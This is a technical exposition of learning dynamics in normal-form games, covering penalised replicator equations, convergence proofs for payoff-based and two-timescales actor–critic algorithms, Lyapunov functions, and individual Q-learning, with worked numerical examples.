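According to Coucheney and colleagues, two earlier papers each contain a two-player version of their strategy equation. Their own equation covers any number of players and a whole class of penalty functions. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that the expected motion of smooth fictitious play and that of reinforcement learning with experimentation are both perturbed forms of the replicator equation. He concluded that the two models will in many cases behave alike in the long run. Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel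 (2005), in *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games*, used evolutionary dynamics to predict the paths of players who learn action values, to help engineers choose the parameters.

With two actions, A and B, and x the probability of A, the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[u(A) − u(B) − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

In the earlier single-player example, A always gives a payoff of 1 and B always gives 0.5. The log-odds z = ln(x/(1 − x)) follow dz/dt = 0.5 − Tz, so they approach 0.5/T from any starting point with 0 < x < 1. The player's probability of choosing A therefore approaches 0.88 at T = 0.25 and 0.993 at T = 0.1.

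### Other penalty functions

The derivation works for any penalty that is a sum of identical terms, h(x) = Σ θ(x(a)), as long as θ is smooth, convex and suitably steep at zero. Let w(a) = 1/θ″(x(a)), and let angle brackets stand for an average over actions with weights proportional to w. The strategy equation is then

dx(a)/dt = w(a)(u(a) − ⟨u⟩) − Tw(a)(θ′(x(a)) − ⟨θ′⟩).

For negative entropy, w(a) = x(a), which gives back the equation above. For the Burg penalty, θ(x) = −ln x and w(a) = x(a)². The Tsallis penalty, θ(x) = (x − x^q)/(1 − q) with q between 0 and 1, has w(a) = x(a)^(2−q)/q and covers the range between them. It approaches negative entropy as q goes to 1, and it approaches a multiple of the Burg penalty, apart from a constant, as q goes to 0.

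The choice of penalty affects how often the player uses inferior actions. In the one-player example at T = 0.1, she chooses the better action, A, with probability 0.84 under the Burg penalty and 0.993 under logit choice. As T falls, the probability of an inferior action falls in proportion to T under the Burg penalty but exponentially in 1/T under logit choice. The Burg penalty therefore lets her keep better track of the payoffs to inferior actions, but it lowers her average payoff.

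The Burg penalty is also linked to biology. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues connect payoff-based learning to replicator–mutator dynamics, in which mutation keeps every type present in a population. In the simplest such model, mutation adds probability to each action at a constant rate ε and removes it in proportion to the action's current probability. At a rest point with all actions in use, u(a) + ε/x(a) is the same for every action, which is the condition for a Nash distribution under the Burg penalty at temperature ε.

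Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, study undiscounted scores and allow penalties that are not infinitely steep at the boundary. A simple example is half the sum of the squared probabilities. With two actions, the player then chooses A with probability x = (1 + y(A) − y(B))/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so she stops using B once her score for A leads by 1. This does no harm if she still observes the payoff B would have given. A learner who observes only her own payoffs would get no further information about B, so she has good reason to use a steep penalty.

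### Positive, zero and negative discount rates

At a rest point with every action in use, u(a) − Tθ′(x(a)) must be the same for all of a player's actions. For T > 0, this is the first-order condition for maximising Σ x(a)u(a) − Th(x). That function is strictly concave, so only its maximum satisfies the condition. The rest points with all actions in use are therefore exactly the Nash distributions at temperature T. As in the replicator equation, there are also rest points on the boundary, which are the Nash distributions of smaller games with some actions removed.

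When T > 0, a solution that starts with all actions in use cannot approach the boundary. If no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, a score gains at most M per unit of time and loses T times its own size, so it cannot exceed M/T in the long run. Because the scores are bounded, every probability stays away from zero. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the scores end up at most 1/T apart, and under logit choice each action keeps a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). This bound is 0.018 at T = 0.25 and 0.000045 at T = 0.1.

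In potential games, Coucheney and colleagues prove convergence with the function

F(x) = TΣh − U,

where the sum runs over the players' penalties. In a partnership game this is the earlier Lyapunov function L with its sign reversed. Under the entropy penalty, each player contributes to the rate of change of F an amount equal to

−Var(u(a) − T ln x(a)),

where the variance is over her own mixed strategy. A variance cannot be negative, so F never increases. It stops falling only when u(a) − T ln x(a) is the same for all of each player's actions, which is the condition for a Nash distribution. At T = 0 the calculation reduces to the earlier one for the replicator equation.

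Outside potential games they have a weaker result. When each player's strategy is described by the differences between her scores, any small region of starting points loses volume as it moves. For T > 0, the volume shrinks at rate T(A − N), where A is the total number of actions across all players and N is the number of players. This rules out cycles in games with two players and two actions each, because the area inside a closed orbit would have to stay constant. In matching pennies, solutions of the replicator equation circle the mixed equilibrium forever, but any positive T makes them spiral inwards. Near the equilibrium, their distance from it shrinks at rate T. In larger games, cycles are possible even though volume shrinks.

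| | T > 0 | T = 0 | T < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs with most weight | Recent ones | All equal | Oldest ones |
| Rest points with all actions in use | Nash distributions at temperature T | Nash equilibria | Nash distributions of the game with all payoffs reversed in sign |
| Volume in score differences | Shrinks | Stays constant | Grows |
| Points that attract all nearby solutions | Only Nash distributions, including those close to strict Nash equilibria if T is small | Exactly the strict Nash equilibria | Exactly the pure profiles |

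In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who deviates alone would lose. Such an equilibrium must be pure, since a player who mixes is indifferent between the actions she mixes. At T = 0, conservation of volume rules out mixed attractors, as it does for the replicator equation.

When T is negative, a player gives the most weight to her oldest observations, and early leads in the strategies' scores compound. If z is the difference between two strategies' scores, dz/dt is the current difference between their payoffs plus |T|z. Once z exceeds the largest possible payoff difference divided by |T|, later payoffs cannot reverse the lead. Every pure profile therefore attracts the solutions that start close enough to it, even if all the players would do better by deviating.

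Without randomness, T = 0 seems the best choice in continuous time for reaching a pure Nash equilibrium, since it leads to the equilibrium itself rather than a smoothed version. For learning from random payoffs, Coucheney and colleagues recommend a small positive T, because each shock to a score then fades. With T = 0, a shock stays in the score for good. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, studied undiscounted learning of this kind, known as follow-the-regularised-leader, with random shocks that never die down. They found that in any game and at any level of noise, each player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a pure one in finite time. If it does not stay there, it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of some pure strategy.

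### A game in which the Nash distribution splits

Coucheney and colleagues illustrate the equation with a 2×2 game in which both players get nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1; if both choose B, these payoffs are reversed. Although the players disagree about which outcome is better, this is a potential game. Its potential function U equals 3 when they coordinate on either action, 2 when each chooses her own favourite, and 0 when each chooses the other's favourite.

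At high T there is only one Nash distribution, in which each player leans equally towards her own favourite. At T = 2, for example, each chooses it with probability 0.58. When T falls below about 0.935, this Nash distribution becomes unstable and two stable ones branch off from it. The stable ones approach the two strict equilibria as T goes to zero.

The critical value follows from the equations for the log-odds. Let x and y be the players' probabilities of choosing A, with log-odds z₁ and z₂. Then

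dz₁/dt = 4y − 1 − Tz₁ and dz₂/dt = 4x − 3 − Tz₂.

A small rise in z₂ raises y by y(1 − y) times that amount, and so raises player 1's incentive to choose A by 4y(1 − y) times that amount. Discounting counteracts this at rate T. In the Nash distribution where both players lean equally towards their preferred actions, y = 1 − x, and a shift by both players towards the same action grows at the rate 4x(1 − x) − T. This rate is zero when T = 0.935 and x = 0.628, which confirms the published value.

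Below the threshold, the player with less at stake mixes more. Coordinating on A is worth 3 to player 1 but only 1 to player 2, so in one stable Nash distribution at T = 0.5, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.993 and player 2 chooses it with probability 0.875.

When T becomes negative, the two profiles in which the players fail to coordinate begin to attract nearby solutions, at first only from small regions. The slides *Distributed Learning based on Entropy-Driven Game Dynamics* (Gaujal, Coucheney and Mertikopoulos, 2014) show the solutions at T = −0.2 and T = −4. By T = −4, only one rest point with all actions in use remains, and solutions move away from it towards the four pure profiles.

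### Learning from one's own payoffs

To turn the equations into learning rules, Coucheney and colleagues replace continuous motion with small random steps. Their Algorithm 1 updates the scores. After each round, every player receives an unbiased estimate û(a) of the payoff of each action, sets

y(a) ← y(a) + γ(û(a) − Ty(a)),

and chooses her next strategy by applying the smooth best response to the new scores. In a potential game, this converges with probability 1 to Nash distributions at temperature T if the estimates are bounded and the step sizes meet the two usual conditions. A payoff-only learner has no direct source for such estimates.

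The player could divide the payoff she received by the probability of the action she played, but the resulting estimates are so volatile that no one has proved the scores stay bounded. Gaujal and colleagues report that this version works well in practice but describe the missing proof as "hard (impossible?)".

Algorithm 2 avoids the difficulty by applying the same trick to the strategy equation. Suppose the player chose action b and received û. Her estimate is û/x(b) for b and zero for everything else. In the replicator term, the factor x(b) in front cancels the division by x(b), so no small denominator remains. Under the entropy penalty the update for every action a is

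x(a) ← x(a) + γ[(1(a) − x(a))û − Tx(a)(ln x(a) − Σ x(c) ln x(c))],

where 1(a) is 1 for the action played and 0 for the others. Without the last term, this is the linear reward-inaction scheme, with its risk of lock-in.

For example, suppose a player with two actions plays the first, which had probability x = 0.6, and receives û = 1, with γ = 0.1 and T = 0.25. The reinforcement in the brackets is 0.4. The probability-weighted average of the log-probabilities is −0.673, and ln 0.6 is −0.511, so the penalty is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.162 = 0.024. The new probability is 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.024), which is about 0.638, compared with 0.64 under the reward-inaction scheme. If the payoff had been zero, the reward-inaction scheme would have left x unchanged, while the penalty would have lowered it to about 0.598.

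The penalty matters more near the boundary. If the player starts from x = 0.99 and again plays the first action for a payoff of 1, the reinforcement is 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.011, so the probability of that action falls slightly even though the action has just earned the highest possible payoff.

Other penalties need only different weights. Under the Burg penalty, the step from x = 0.6 leads to about 0.616. The player never has to compute a smooth best response, which has no simple formula for most penalties.

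### Why no probability can shrink to zero

The convergence proof for Algorithm 2 depends on a lemma showing that every probability stays above a positive floor. The lemma assumes that T is positive, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and no step exceeds a bound K that depends only on T and the penalty. It also assumes that xθ″(x) stays above a positive constant, so that the weight 1/θ″ offsets the division by a small probability. The entropy, Tsallis and Burg penalties satisfy this last condition.

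For the entropy penalty, a short calculation shows how the lemma works. The worst that can happen to an action is that the player chooses a different one and receives a payoff of 1. If she has m actions, the average of ln x(c) is at least −ln m, so this round multiplies x(a) by at least

1 − γ[1 + T(ln x(a) + ln m)].

When x(a) is below exp(−1/T)/m, the square bracket is negative and the probability rises, whatever she played or earned. When x(a) is above that threshold, one step at most halves it if γ is at most 1/(2(1 + T ln m)). The probability therefore never falls below the smaller of its starting value and half the threshold. With two actions, half the threshold is about 0.005 at T = 0.25 and 0.00001 at T = 0.1.

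This is stronger protection than Erev–Roth learners have, because the penalty restores a neglected action even if the player doesn't try it.

A player who does not know the range of her payoffs cannot scale them to lie between 0 and 1. Coucheney and colleagues suggest she could instead move her strategy away from the boundary whenever it comes too close. Rescaling payoffs also changes the effect of a given T. In the coordination game with payoffs of up to 3, T = 0.3 gives the same Nash distributions as T = 0.1 does once all payoffs are divided by 3.

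### What the convergence theorem covers

Given the lemma, the rest of the proof is standard. The strategies stay within a region where the noise is bounded and the mean dynamics are smooth, and F is a Lyapunov function. Coucheney and colleagues conclude that in any potential game, Algorithm 2 converges with probability 1 to a connected set of Nash distributions at temperature T, provided the step sizes meet the two usual conditions and satisfy the bound K. If the Nash distributions are isolated, as they usually are, this set is a single point.

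The observed payoffs may contain errors, as long as the errors are bounded, have mean zero given the history, and are independent of the action the player has just chosen. They can depend on anything that happened in earlier rounds. Independence from the current action matters because the update multiplies the payoff by an indicator of that action, so an error that tended to be positive whenever the player chose A would make A look better than it is.

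The theorem holds for every positive T, however small, so players can get as close to a Nash equilibrium as the designer wants. Other convergence results for payoff-only learning require a temperature high enough to make the Nash distribution unique. At low temperatures there can be several Nash distributions, and the theorem does not determine which one play reaches. In the coordination game at T = 0.2, play may settle near either player's preferred equilibrium. In a game where one pure equilibrium is better for everyone, players can end up near the worse one, because it is also a local maximum of U.

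The theorem also does not rule out convergence to the unstable Nash distribution between the two stable ones, but Pemantle's argument usually does. Since every action keeps a positive probability, the noise does not fade near the unstable point, whereas at T = 0 it can fade near a pure profile. The argument still needs the payoffs to generate noise in the unstable direction. They do in the coordination game, because both players move towards A when both choose A, and towards B when both choose B.

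The published theorem covers only potential games, but the same approach gives convergence in some others. In matching pennies, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the strategy equation has a single rest point that attracts every solution in which all actions are in use. The lemma holds in any game, so the general theorem on global attractors applies, and Algorithm 2 converges to even mixing with probability 1. For larger games without a potential, the outcome depends on whether the strategy equation has cycles.

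### Delayed payoffs and unsynchronised updates

In Algorithm 2, all players update in every round, and each payoff depends only on the actions of that round. Both assumptions often fail in wireless networks. Users who share a channel decide at different moments whether to transmit, and because messages take time to arrive, the result of a transmission may depend on what others did earlier.

Algorithm 3 uses the same update, but each player applies it at her own times and sets her step size by counting only her own updates. Coucheney and colleagues prove that the conclusions of the convergence theorem still hold under three further conditions. Step sizes must have the form K/n, with K small enough for the lemma, delays must be bounded, and the set of players who update must follow a Markov chain that gives each player a fixed, positive long-run frequency of updates. Players may therefore take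 turns at random or update in correlated groups, as long as none of them stops updating.

Delays become harmless because the steps shrink. Suppose payoffs arrive ten rounds late and K = 0.4. Around round 1,000, each step is about 0.0004, so a strategy can move by only about 0.004 between the actions and the payoff they determine. This shift goes to zero as n grows.

Coucheney and colleagues account for unequal update frequencies by multiplying the right-hand side of each player's strategy equation by her own rate λᵢ. The rest points do not change, since a positive multiple of zero is still zero. F is still a Lyapunov function, because each player's contribution to its change, which was minus a variance, is now minus λᵢ times that variance. With steps of K/n, the difference in speed may disappear in the long run, because a player who updates half as often has made half as many updates by any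 given date, so her steps at that date are twice as large.

A player who updates less often moves more slowly towards the same smooth best response. This is because the rate λᵢ multiplies the payoff and penalty terms alike, whereas a change in temperature alters their relative size. *Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013), an earlier version of the work, instead describes a lower update rate as a higher temperature, which would make players who skip rounds choose more evenly. The equation does not support this interpretation, and the later version omits it.

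This robustness covers only differences in timing. All players still follow the penalised strategy equation with the same T, and the game must still have a potential.

### The simulation and the cost of a small T

Coucheney and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on the coordination game with T = 0.2 and steps of 1/(5 + n^0.6). They drew 10,000 random starting strategies and reported that more than 99 per cent had come within 0.001 of the game's equilibria after ten rounds. In the earlier version, they gave the same settings and percentage but a distance of 0.01.

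Neither result is possible with these settings. At T = 0.2, player 2 chooses A with probability 0.9933 in the stable Nash distribution near player 1's favourite equilibrium. This is 0.0067 away from the pure equilibrium, so "within 0.001" can only refer to distance from the Nash distribution. But ten steps of this size add up to only about 1.3, which is too little to get that close from most starting points.

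Suppose the run is as lucky as possible, with both players choosing A in all ten rounds. Player 2 earns 1 each time, so each round multiplies her probability of B by 1 − γₙ before the penalty is applied. The penalty raises that probability once A is the more likely action. The ten factors multiply to 0.24, so for her probability of A to finish within 0.001 of 0.9933, it must have started at 0.968 or higher. The same holds for player 1's probability of B near the other equilibrium. If the starting strategies were spread evenly over all possibilities, only about 6 per cent would meet either requirement, or about 13 per cent for a distance of 0.01.

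From an even start, the mean dynamics would need more than 400 rounds to come within 0.001. The published plots may reflect larger steps or many updates per plotted iteration. Either way, the simulation does not support Coucheney and colleagues' conclusion that Algorithm 2 converges within a few iterations even when T is small, though the convergence theorem does not depend on the simulation.

They write that the bound on the step size in their lemma is roughly proportional to T, so a smaller T makes play more accurate but requires smaller steps and slows learning. They leave the choice of T to rules of thumb for each problem. For the entropy penalty, however, the calculation above gives a bound that hardly depends on T. With two actions, it is 0.43 at T = 0.25 and 0.47 at T = 0.1.

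Learning is slow at small T mainly because of the mean dynamics. In the one-player example, the log-odds approach 0.5/T at rate T, so a smaller T moves the target further away and slows the approach. Closing 90% of the gap takes 2.3/T units of time, or about 9 units at T = 0.25 and 23 at T = 0.1.

The number of rounds this takes depends on the step size. At T = 0.25 with steps of 0.4/n, the gap shrinks like n^(−0.1), the same impractically slow rate as in the reward-inaction example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. With steps of 0.4/n^0.6, which Algorithm 2 also allows, the gap first shrinks tenfold after about 300 rounds. The proof for Algorithm 3 requires steps of the form K/n, so the guarantee for players with delays and separate clocks covers only the much slower schedule.

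## Learning action values quickly and strategies slowly

Coucheney and colleagues' Algorithm 2 turns each payoff directly into a change of strategy. In Leslie and Collins's earlier algorithm, a player instead estimates the value of each of her actions and separately moves her strategy towards the smooth best response to those estimates. Strategies change ever more slowly relative to the estimates, so the estimates stay accurate even though the other players are learning too.

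### The two-timescales algorithm

In round n, player i draws an action from her mixed strategy πᵢ and receives a payoff R. She then makes two updates:

πᵢ ← (1 − λₙ)πᵢ + λₙβᵢ(Qᵢ)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + μₙ(R − Q(a)), for the action a that she played.

Here βᵢ(Qᵢ) is the smooth best response to her action values from before the round. Both step sizes must meet the two usual conditions, and the ratio λₙ/μₙ must tend to zero. For example, with λₙ = 1/n and μₙ = n^(−0.6), the ratio is 0.063 at round 1,000 and 0.004 at round 1,000,000.

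Suppose a player in the matching game has action values of 0.7 and 0.3, chooses her first action with probability 0.6, and uses logit choice at τ = 0.25. Her smooth best response gives the first action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.4/0.25)), or about 0.832. If her strategy step is 0.05, the new probability is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.832, or about 0.612. If she played the first action and received 1, a value step of 0.1 raises its value from 0.7 to 0.73, while the other value stays at 0.3.

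If she had received 0 instead, the value would have fallen to 0.63, but her strategy would still have moved to 0.612. The payoff affects her strategy only from the next round, when she aims for 0.848 after the success or 0.789 after the failure. She never divides a payoff by a probability, so a rare action does not produce the volatile estimates that prevented a proof for Algorithm 1.

Engineers call this an actor–critic method. The mixed strategy is the actor, and the action values are the critic, used to assess the current strategies. Such methods come from the study of Markov decision processes, in which a single decision maker's actions also affect the situation she faces next. Leslie and Collins adapted an analysis of that problem by Konda and Borkar, who also updated the actor more slowly than the critic.

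### Why the values keep up

An average with step size μ mostly reflects the last 1/μ observations. At round 10,000, a value step of n^(−0.6) is about 0.004, so each value averages roughly the last 250 plays of its action. With strategy steps of 1/n, no probability can change by more than about 0.025 in 250 rounds. At round 1,000,000, the value averages about 4,000 plays, and no probability can change by more than about 0.004 in 4,000 rounds. The average therefore becomes less noisy, and the quantity it measures changes less over the period it covers. A less common action takes more rounds to collect the same number of plays, but the same reasoning applies as long as its probability stays above some positive floor.

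The general result behind this is due to the engineer Vivek Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. Consider a slow process X and a fast process Y:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + λₙ(F(Xₙ, Yₙ) + noise)

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + μₙ(G(Xₙ, Yₙ) + noise),

where λₙ/μₙ tends to zero. Suppose that for every fixed x, the equation dY/dt = G(x, Y) has a single rest point ξ(x) that attracts all solutions, and that ξ(x) does not change too sharply with x. If both processes also stay bounded and F, G and the noise are well behaved, then Yₙ − ξ(Xₙ) tends to zero with probability 1. The slow process follows the equation

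dX/dt = F(X, ξ(X)),

as if Y were always exactly at its rest point.

The first step of the proof is to measure time by the fast steps. The slow update is then μₙ times a term containing the factor λₙ/μₙ. This factor tends to zero, so in the limit X stays constant while Y converges to ξ(X). The next step is to measure time by the slow steps and replace Yₙ by ξ(Xₙ), with an error that tends to zero. In *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, Borkar (2024) describes the slow part as "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast part as "quasi-equilibrated" relative to the slow one. If the fast equation has several rest points or cycles, the slow process may no longer have a single direction of motion at each point.

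In the game, X consists of all the players' strategies and Y of all their action values. With the strategies fixed, the values follow

dQ(a)/dt = πᵢ(a)(rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) − Q(a)).

The gap between an action's value and its true expected payoff shrinks at rate πᵢ(a), so the values converge to a unique rest point from any start, provided that no probability goes to zero. The probabilities stay away from zero because the values never leave the range set by the payoffs and the starting values. In the matching game at τ = 0.25, with starting values between 0 and 1, every smooth best response gives each action a probability of at least 0.018. The strategy is a weighted average of such responses and the starting strategy, so its probabilities are also bounded away from zero.

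Leslie and Collins conclude that the difference between each action value and that action's current expected payoff tends to zero with probability 1. This holds in any finite game, even if the strategies never converge.

A more obvious way to get accurate estimates is for all the players to freeze their strategies, play until they know what each action is worth, adjust their strategies a little and repeat. Leslie (2025), in *Multiple-timescales learning in games*, describes the two-timescales method as a replacement for this inner loop. With two timescales, the players don't have to agree when to freeze or decide how many rounds are enough.

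### The link with smooth fictitious play

Since the values are accurate in the long run, the slow equation is

dπᵢ/dt = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − πᵢ,

known as the smooth best response dynamics. They are also the mean dynamics of smooth fictitious play, whose players need far more information. In the version studied by Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, random shocks change the payoffs before each round, and each player sees her own shocks before she plays the best reply to her opponents' past frequencies.

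Let x be the list of all players' frequencies after k rounds. Round k + 1 changes x by 1/(k + 1) times the difference between the actions played in that round and x. On average, those actions equal the smooth best responses β(x), so the expected change is (β(x) − x)/(k + 1). This gives the equation above with x in place of π.

The two processes still differ, because the record of past play moves along the solutions in smooth fictitious play, with current strategies given by β(x), while the strategies themselves do so in Leslie and Collins's two-timescales algorithm. For example, if x = 0.6 for both players of the matching game at τ = 0.25, smooth fictitious players choose their first action with probability 0.69. Players using the two-timescales algorithm with π = 0.6 choose it with probability 0.6 and only gradually move towards 0.69. The difference disappears at a Nash distribution.

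The differential equation's guarantees for players who know the game and watch each other thus also apply to payoff-only learners, as do its failures. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that smooth fictitious play converges in a broad class of 2×2 games but almost surely does not converge in a three-player version of matching pennies with little noise.

### Lyapunov functions for the two main classes of games

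Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, give Lyapunov functions for two-player partnership games and two-player zero-sum games. Under logit choice, both functions change at a rate that depends on how far each player is from her smooth best response, as measured by

Dᵢ = Σ (βᵢ(a) − πᵢ(a))(ln βᵢ(a) − ln πᵢ(a)).

The two brackets always have the same sign, so Dᵢ is positive unless πᵢ = βᵢ, in which case it is zero.

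For partnership games the function is the earlier L, which rises along every solution. Under logit choice, its slope with respect to πᵢ(a) is τ(ln βᵢ(a) − ln πᵢ(a)), plus a constant that is the same for all of the player's actions. Multiplying each slope by the speed βᵢ(a) − πᵢ(a) and adding up gives

dL/dt = τ Σ Dᵢ,

because the changes in a player's probabilities sum to zero and the constants drop out. Leslie and Collins extend the result from two players to any number.

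Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that the argument also covers potential games. A player's smooth best response does not change when an amount that depends only on the others' actions is added to her payoff, and adding such amounts turns any potential game into a partnership game with common payoff U.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the common payoff is always zero and L no longer works. Hofbauer and Hopkins instead add up how much each player is missing. Let Wᵢ(π₋ᵢ) be the largest value of rᵢ(z, π₋ᵢ) + τvᵢ(z) over all her mixed strategies z. Their function is

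V(π) = Σ [Wᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(π) − τvᵢ(πᵢ)],

which is zero at a Nash distribution and positive everywhere else. When player 1 moves towards her smooth best response, she reduces her own shortfall at rate τD₁. But she also changes what player 2 could gain, and player 2's movement does the same to her. These cross effects are r₁(β₁ − π₁, β₂ − π₂) for player 1 and the same expression with r₂ for player 2. Since r₂ = −r₁, they cancel, leaving

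dV/dt = −τ(D₁ + D₂).

With three or more players, the cross effects need not cancel even if the payoffs sum to zero.

V also shows that a two-player zero-sum game has only one Nash distribution at a given temperature. The payoffs r₁(π) and r₂(π) cancel in the sum. Each Wᵢ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of π₋ᵢ, and −τvᵢ is strictly convex, so V is strictly convex and reaches its minimum at only one point.

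In matching pennies at τ = 0.25, solutions spiral into the Nash distribution. Near it, they complete a turn about every 1.6 units of time, and their distance from it shrinks at rate 1. Hofbauer and Hopkins's calculations imply the same rate near the Nash distribution of every two-player zero-sum game, at any temperature. Under Coucheney and colleagues' equation, the rate in matching pennies is T, so convergence is slow when there is little randomness.

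### How far the convergence results reach

With these functions, Leslie and Collins prove that the two-timescales algorithm converges with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games with any number of players. *Reinforcement learning in games*, Leslie's doctoral thesis (2004), adds the condition that a partnership game has at most countably many Nash distributions. Without this condition, the proof shows only that play approaches a connected set of them.

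Hofbauer and Sandholm found that a Lyapunov function does not by itself rule out every other kind of long-run behaviour. If the set of rest points were large enough, small shocks could carry the process along the set to a lower value of L, from which it would climb again. They show that this cannot happen if the smoothing functions have enough derivatives. Entropy meets this condition because it has infinitely many.

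The zero-sum and partnership results also hold when players' payoffs are rescaled. Rescaling a player's payoffs acts like changing her temperature, so Hofbauer and Hopkins adjust for it by weighting the players' terms in the Lyapunov functions. For example, play still converges in matching pennies if one player has three times as much at stake as the other.

Hofbauer and Hopkins note that almost all 2×2 games are rescaled partnership games or rescaled zero-sum games. For each player, let d be the sum of her payoffs when both players choose their first action or both choose their second, minus the sum of her other two payoffs. If d has the same sign for both players, the game is a rescaled partnership game; if the signs are opposite, it is a rescaled zero-sum game. The exceptions are games where d is zero for at least one player, such as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Strategies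 converge in these games too, because that player's smooth best response does not depend on what her opponent does. Her strategy converges to it, and the other player's strategy then converges as well.

In *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets*, Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie (2015) extended the actor–critic approach to potential games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as a transmitter's power level. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over infinitely many actions, so they first had to extend the two-timescales theory to infinite-dimensional spaces.

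### Where play can come to rest

In any game, if the values and strategies converge, the limit must be a Nash distribution with correct action values. Leslie and Collins prove this from the fact that both differential equations must be at rest at a limit. Since every πᵢ(a) is positive, the value equation is at rest only if Q(a) = rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ). The strategy equation is then at rest only if πᵢ = βᵢ(Qᵢ) = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ), which is the definition of a Nash distribution.

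This prevents the lock-in that affects reinforcement with badly chosen step sizes. A player who always receives 0.5 from action B cannot settle on it if A would give her 1, because she keeps trying A and her estimate of its value approaches 1. The algorithm may never converge in games where the smooth best response dynamics cycle, but any point it does converge to is a Nash distribution.

The learning process could in principle settle on an unstable Nash distribution. Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that in a partnership game, the Nash distribution near an isolated equilibrium in which the players mix over all their actions is always unstable at low temperatures. In the matching game, this is the uniform distribution. Pemantle's argument would normally rule out an unstable distribution as a limit, but Leslie and Collins point out that his estimates do not apply here, because the strategy update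 contains no randomness once the values are given. Chance affects strategies only through errors in the values, and those errors shrink to zero. Leslie and Collins nevertheless expect a similar result to hold.

A rough calculation supports them. The errors in the values are small, of order √μ, but each persists for about 1/μ rounds. Over N rounds there are therefore about Nμ separate errors, and each moves the strategy by about λ/√μ in total. Since the errors are equally likely to point either way, their combined effect is of order λ√N. Fresh noise of fixed size in every strategy update would have the same effect. In the matching game the noise also pushes in the unstable direction, as it does for Algorithm 2 in the coordination game.

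Leslie's thesis suggests adding randomness directly to the strategy update. The player draws an action at random from her smooth best response and moves her strategy a small step towards always playing that action, so on average the strategy moves as before.

### What the slow strategy step costs

In rock–scissors–paper, the algorithm does not work well without the condition that λₙ/μₙ tends to zero. Leslie's thesis shows one simulation in which the strategies cycle when both steps have the same speed, and another in which they converge when the strategy step is slower.

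Matching pennies shows how large the difference in speed has to be. Suppose the value step stays at k times the strategy step. Each player then reacts to values that lag behind her opponent's strategy, and in a game where strategies already tend to circle, a late reaction pushes them outwards. Linearising the equations for the strategies and values around even mixing, and writing m = k/2, gives growth rates s that satisfy

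(s + 1)(s + m) = ±im/τ,

where i is the square root of −1. Small deviations die out only if (1 + m)/√m is greater than 1/τ. At τ = 0.25 this requires k to be above about 28, and at τ = 0.1 above about 196. (Deviations also die out if k is very small, below 0.14 at τ = 0.25, since the strategy then follows the values almost at once.)

A designer who knew the game could therefore use a fixed ratio. If the game is unknown, the designer can let the ratio μₙ/λₙ grow without limit so that it eventually passes any threshold, though this may take many rounds. With λₙ = 1/n and μₙ = n^(−0.6), the ratio reaches 28 after about 4,100 rounds and 196 after about 540,000.

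The usual conditions on step sizes leave little room to speed this up. If the steps are powers of n, the value step must shrink faster than n^(−0.5) and the strategy step no faster than 1/n, so the ratio of the value step to the strategy step always grows more slowly than √n. A larger strategy step makes the strategies adjust faster but delays the separation. With λₙ = n^(−0.9), three units of time starting from round 1,000 end at about round 4,100, instead of round 20,000 with λₙ = 1/n, but the ratio reaches 28 only after about 65,000 rounds.

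Leslie used nearly these steps, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.6, in a related rule where the player divides each payoff by a running estimate of her average payoff before reinforcing the action. In matching pennies, play spiralled towards the mixed equilibrium, but "very slowly indeed". He attributes this partly to the rule's differential equation, which barely pulls play inwards near the equilibrium.

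The delay is longer for actions that are rarely played. In a lopsided Nash distribution of the matching game at τ = 0.25, each player chooses her less common action about once in 48 rounds, so its value takes about 48 times as long to adjust as the value of an action she plays every round. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. This does little harm once the players' strategies have settled, but if her opponent changed strategy, a player would be slow to notice that her rarely played action had become the better one.

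The convergence theorem doesn't give the number of rounds that convergence takes. In his 2025 talk, Leslie called the rate of convergence "the elephant in the two-timescales room", and work on explicit bounds is recent.

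## Individual Q-learning

In the two-timescales algorithm, a player stores a value and a probability for each action, and the probabilities must change more and more slowly relative to the values. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, dropped the stored probabilities. A player stores only her action values and each round draws her action from the smooth best response to them. "Individual" means that the values refer to her own actions, not to combinations of everyone's actions.

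An individual Q-learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions, so its learning problem is small. Chapman, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, studied players who estimate a payoff for every combination of actions, which requires them to see what the others do. With ten players and three actions each, such a player needs 59,049 estimates, while an individual Q-learner needs three. In return, these players reach exact Nash equilibria in potential games, which Chapman and colleagues point out is impossible in general for rules with a constant temperature.

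### Dividing by the choice probability

After playing action a and receiving R, an individual Q-learner sets

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (λₙ/β(a))(R − Q(a)),

where β(a) is the probability with which she chose a. Her other values stay the same. Leslie takes the division by β(a) from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. One reason for it is that a player has few chances to correct the value of an action she rarely plays, so each correction should count for more.

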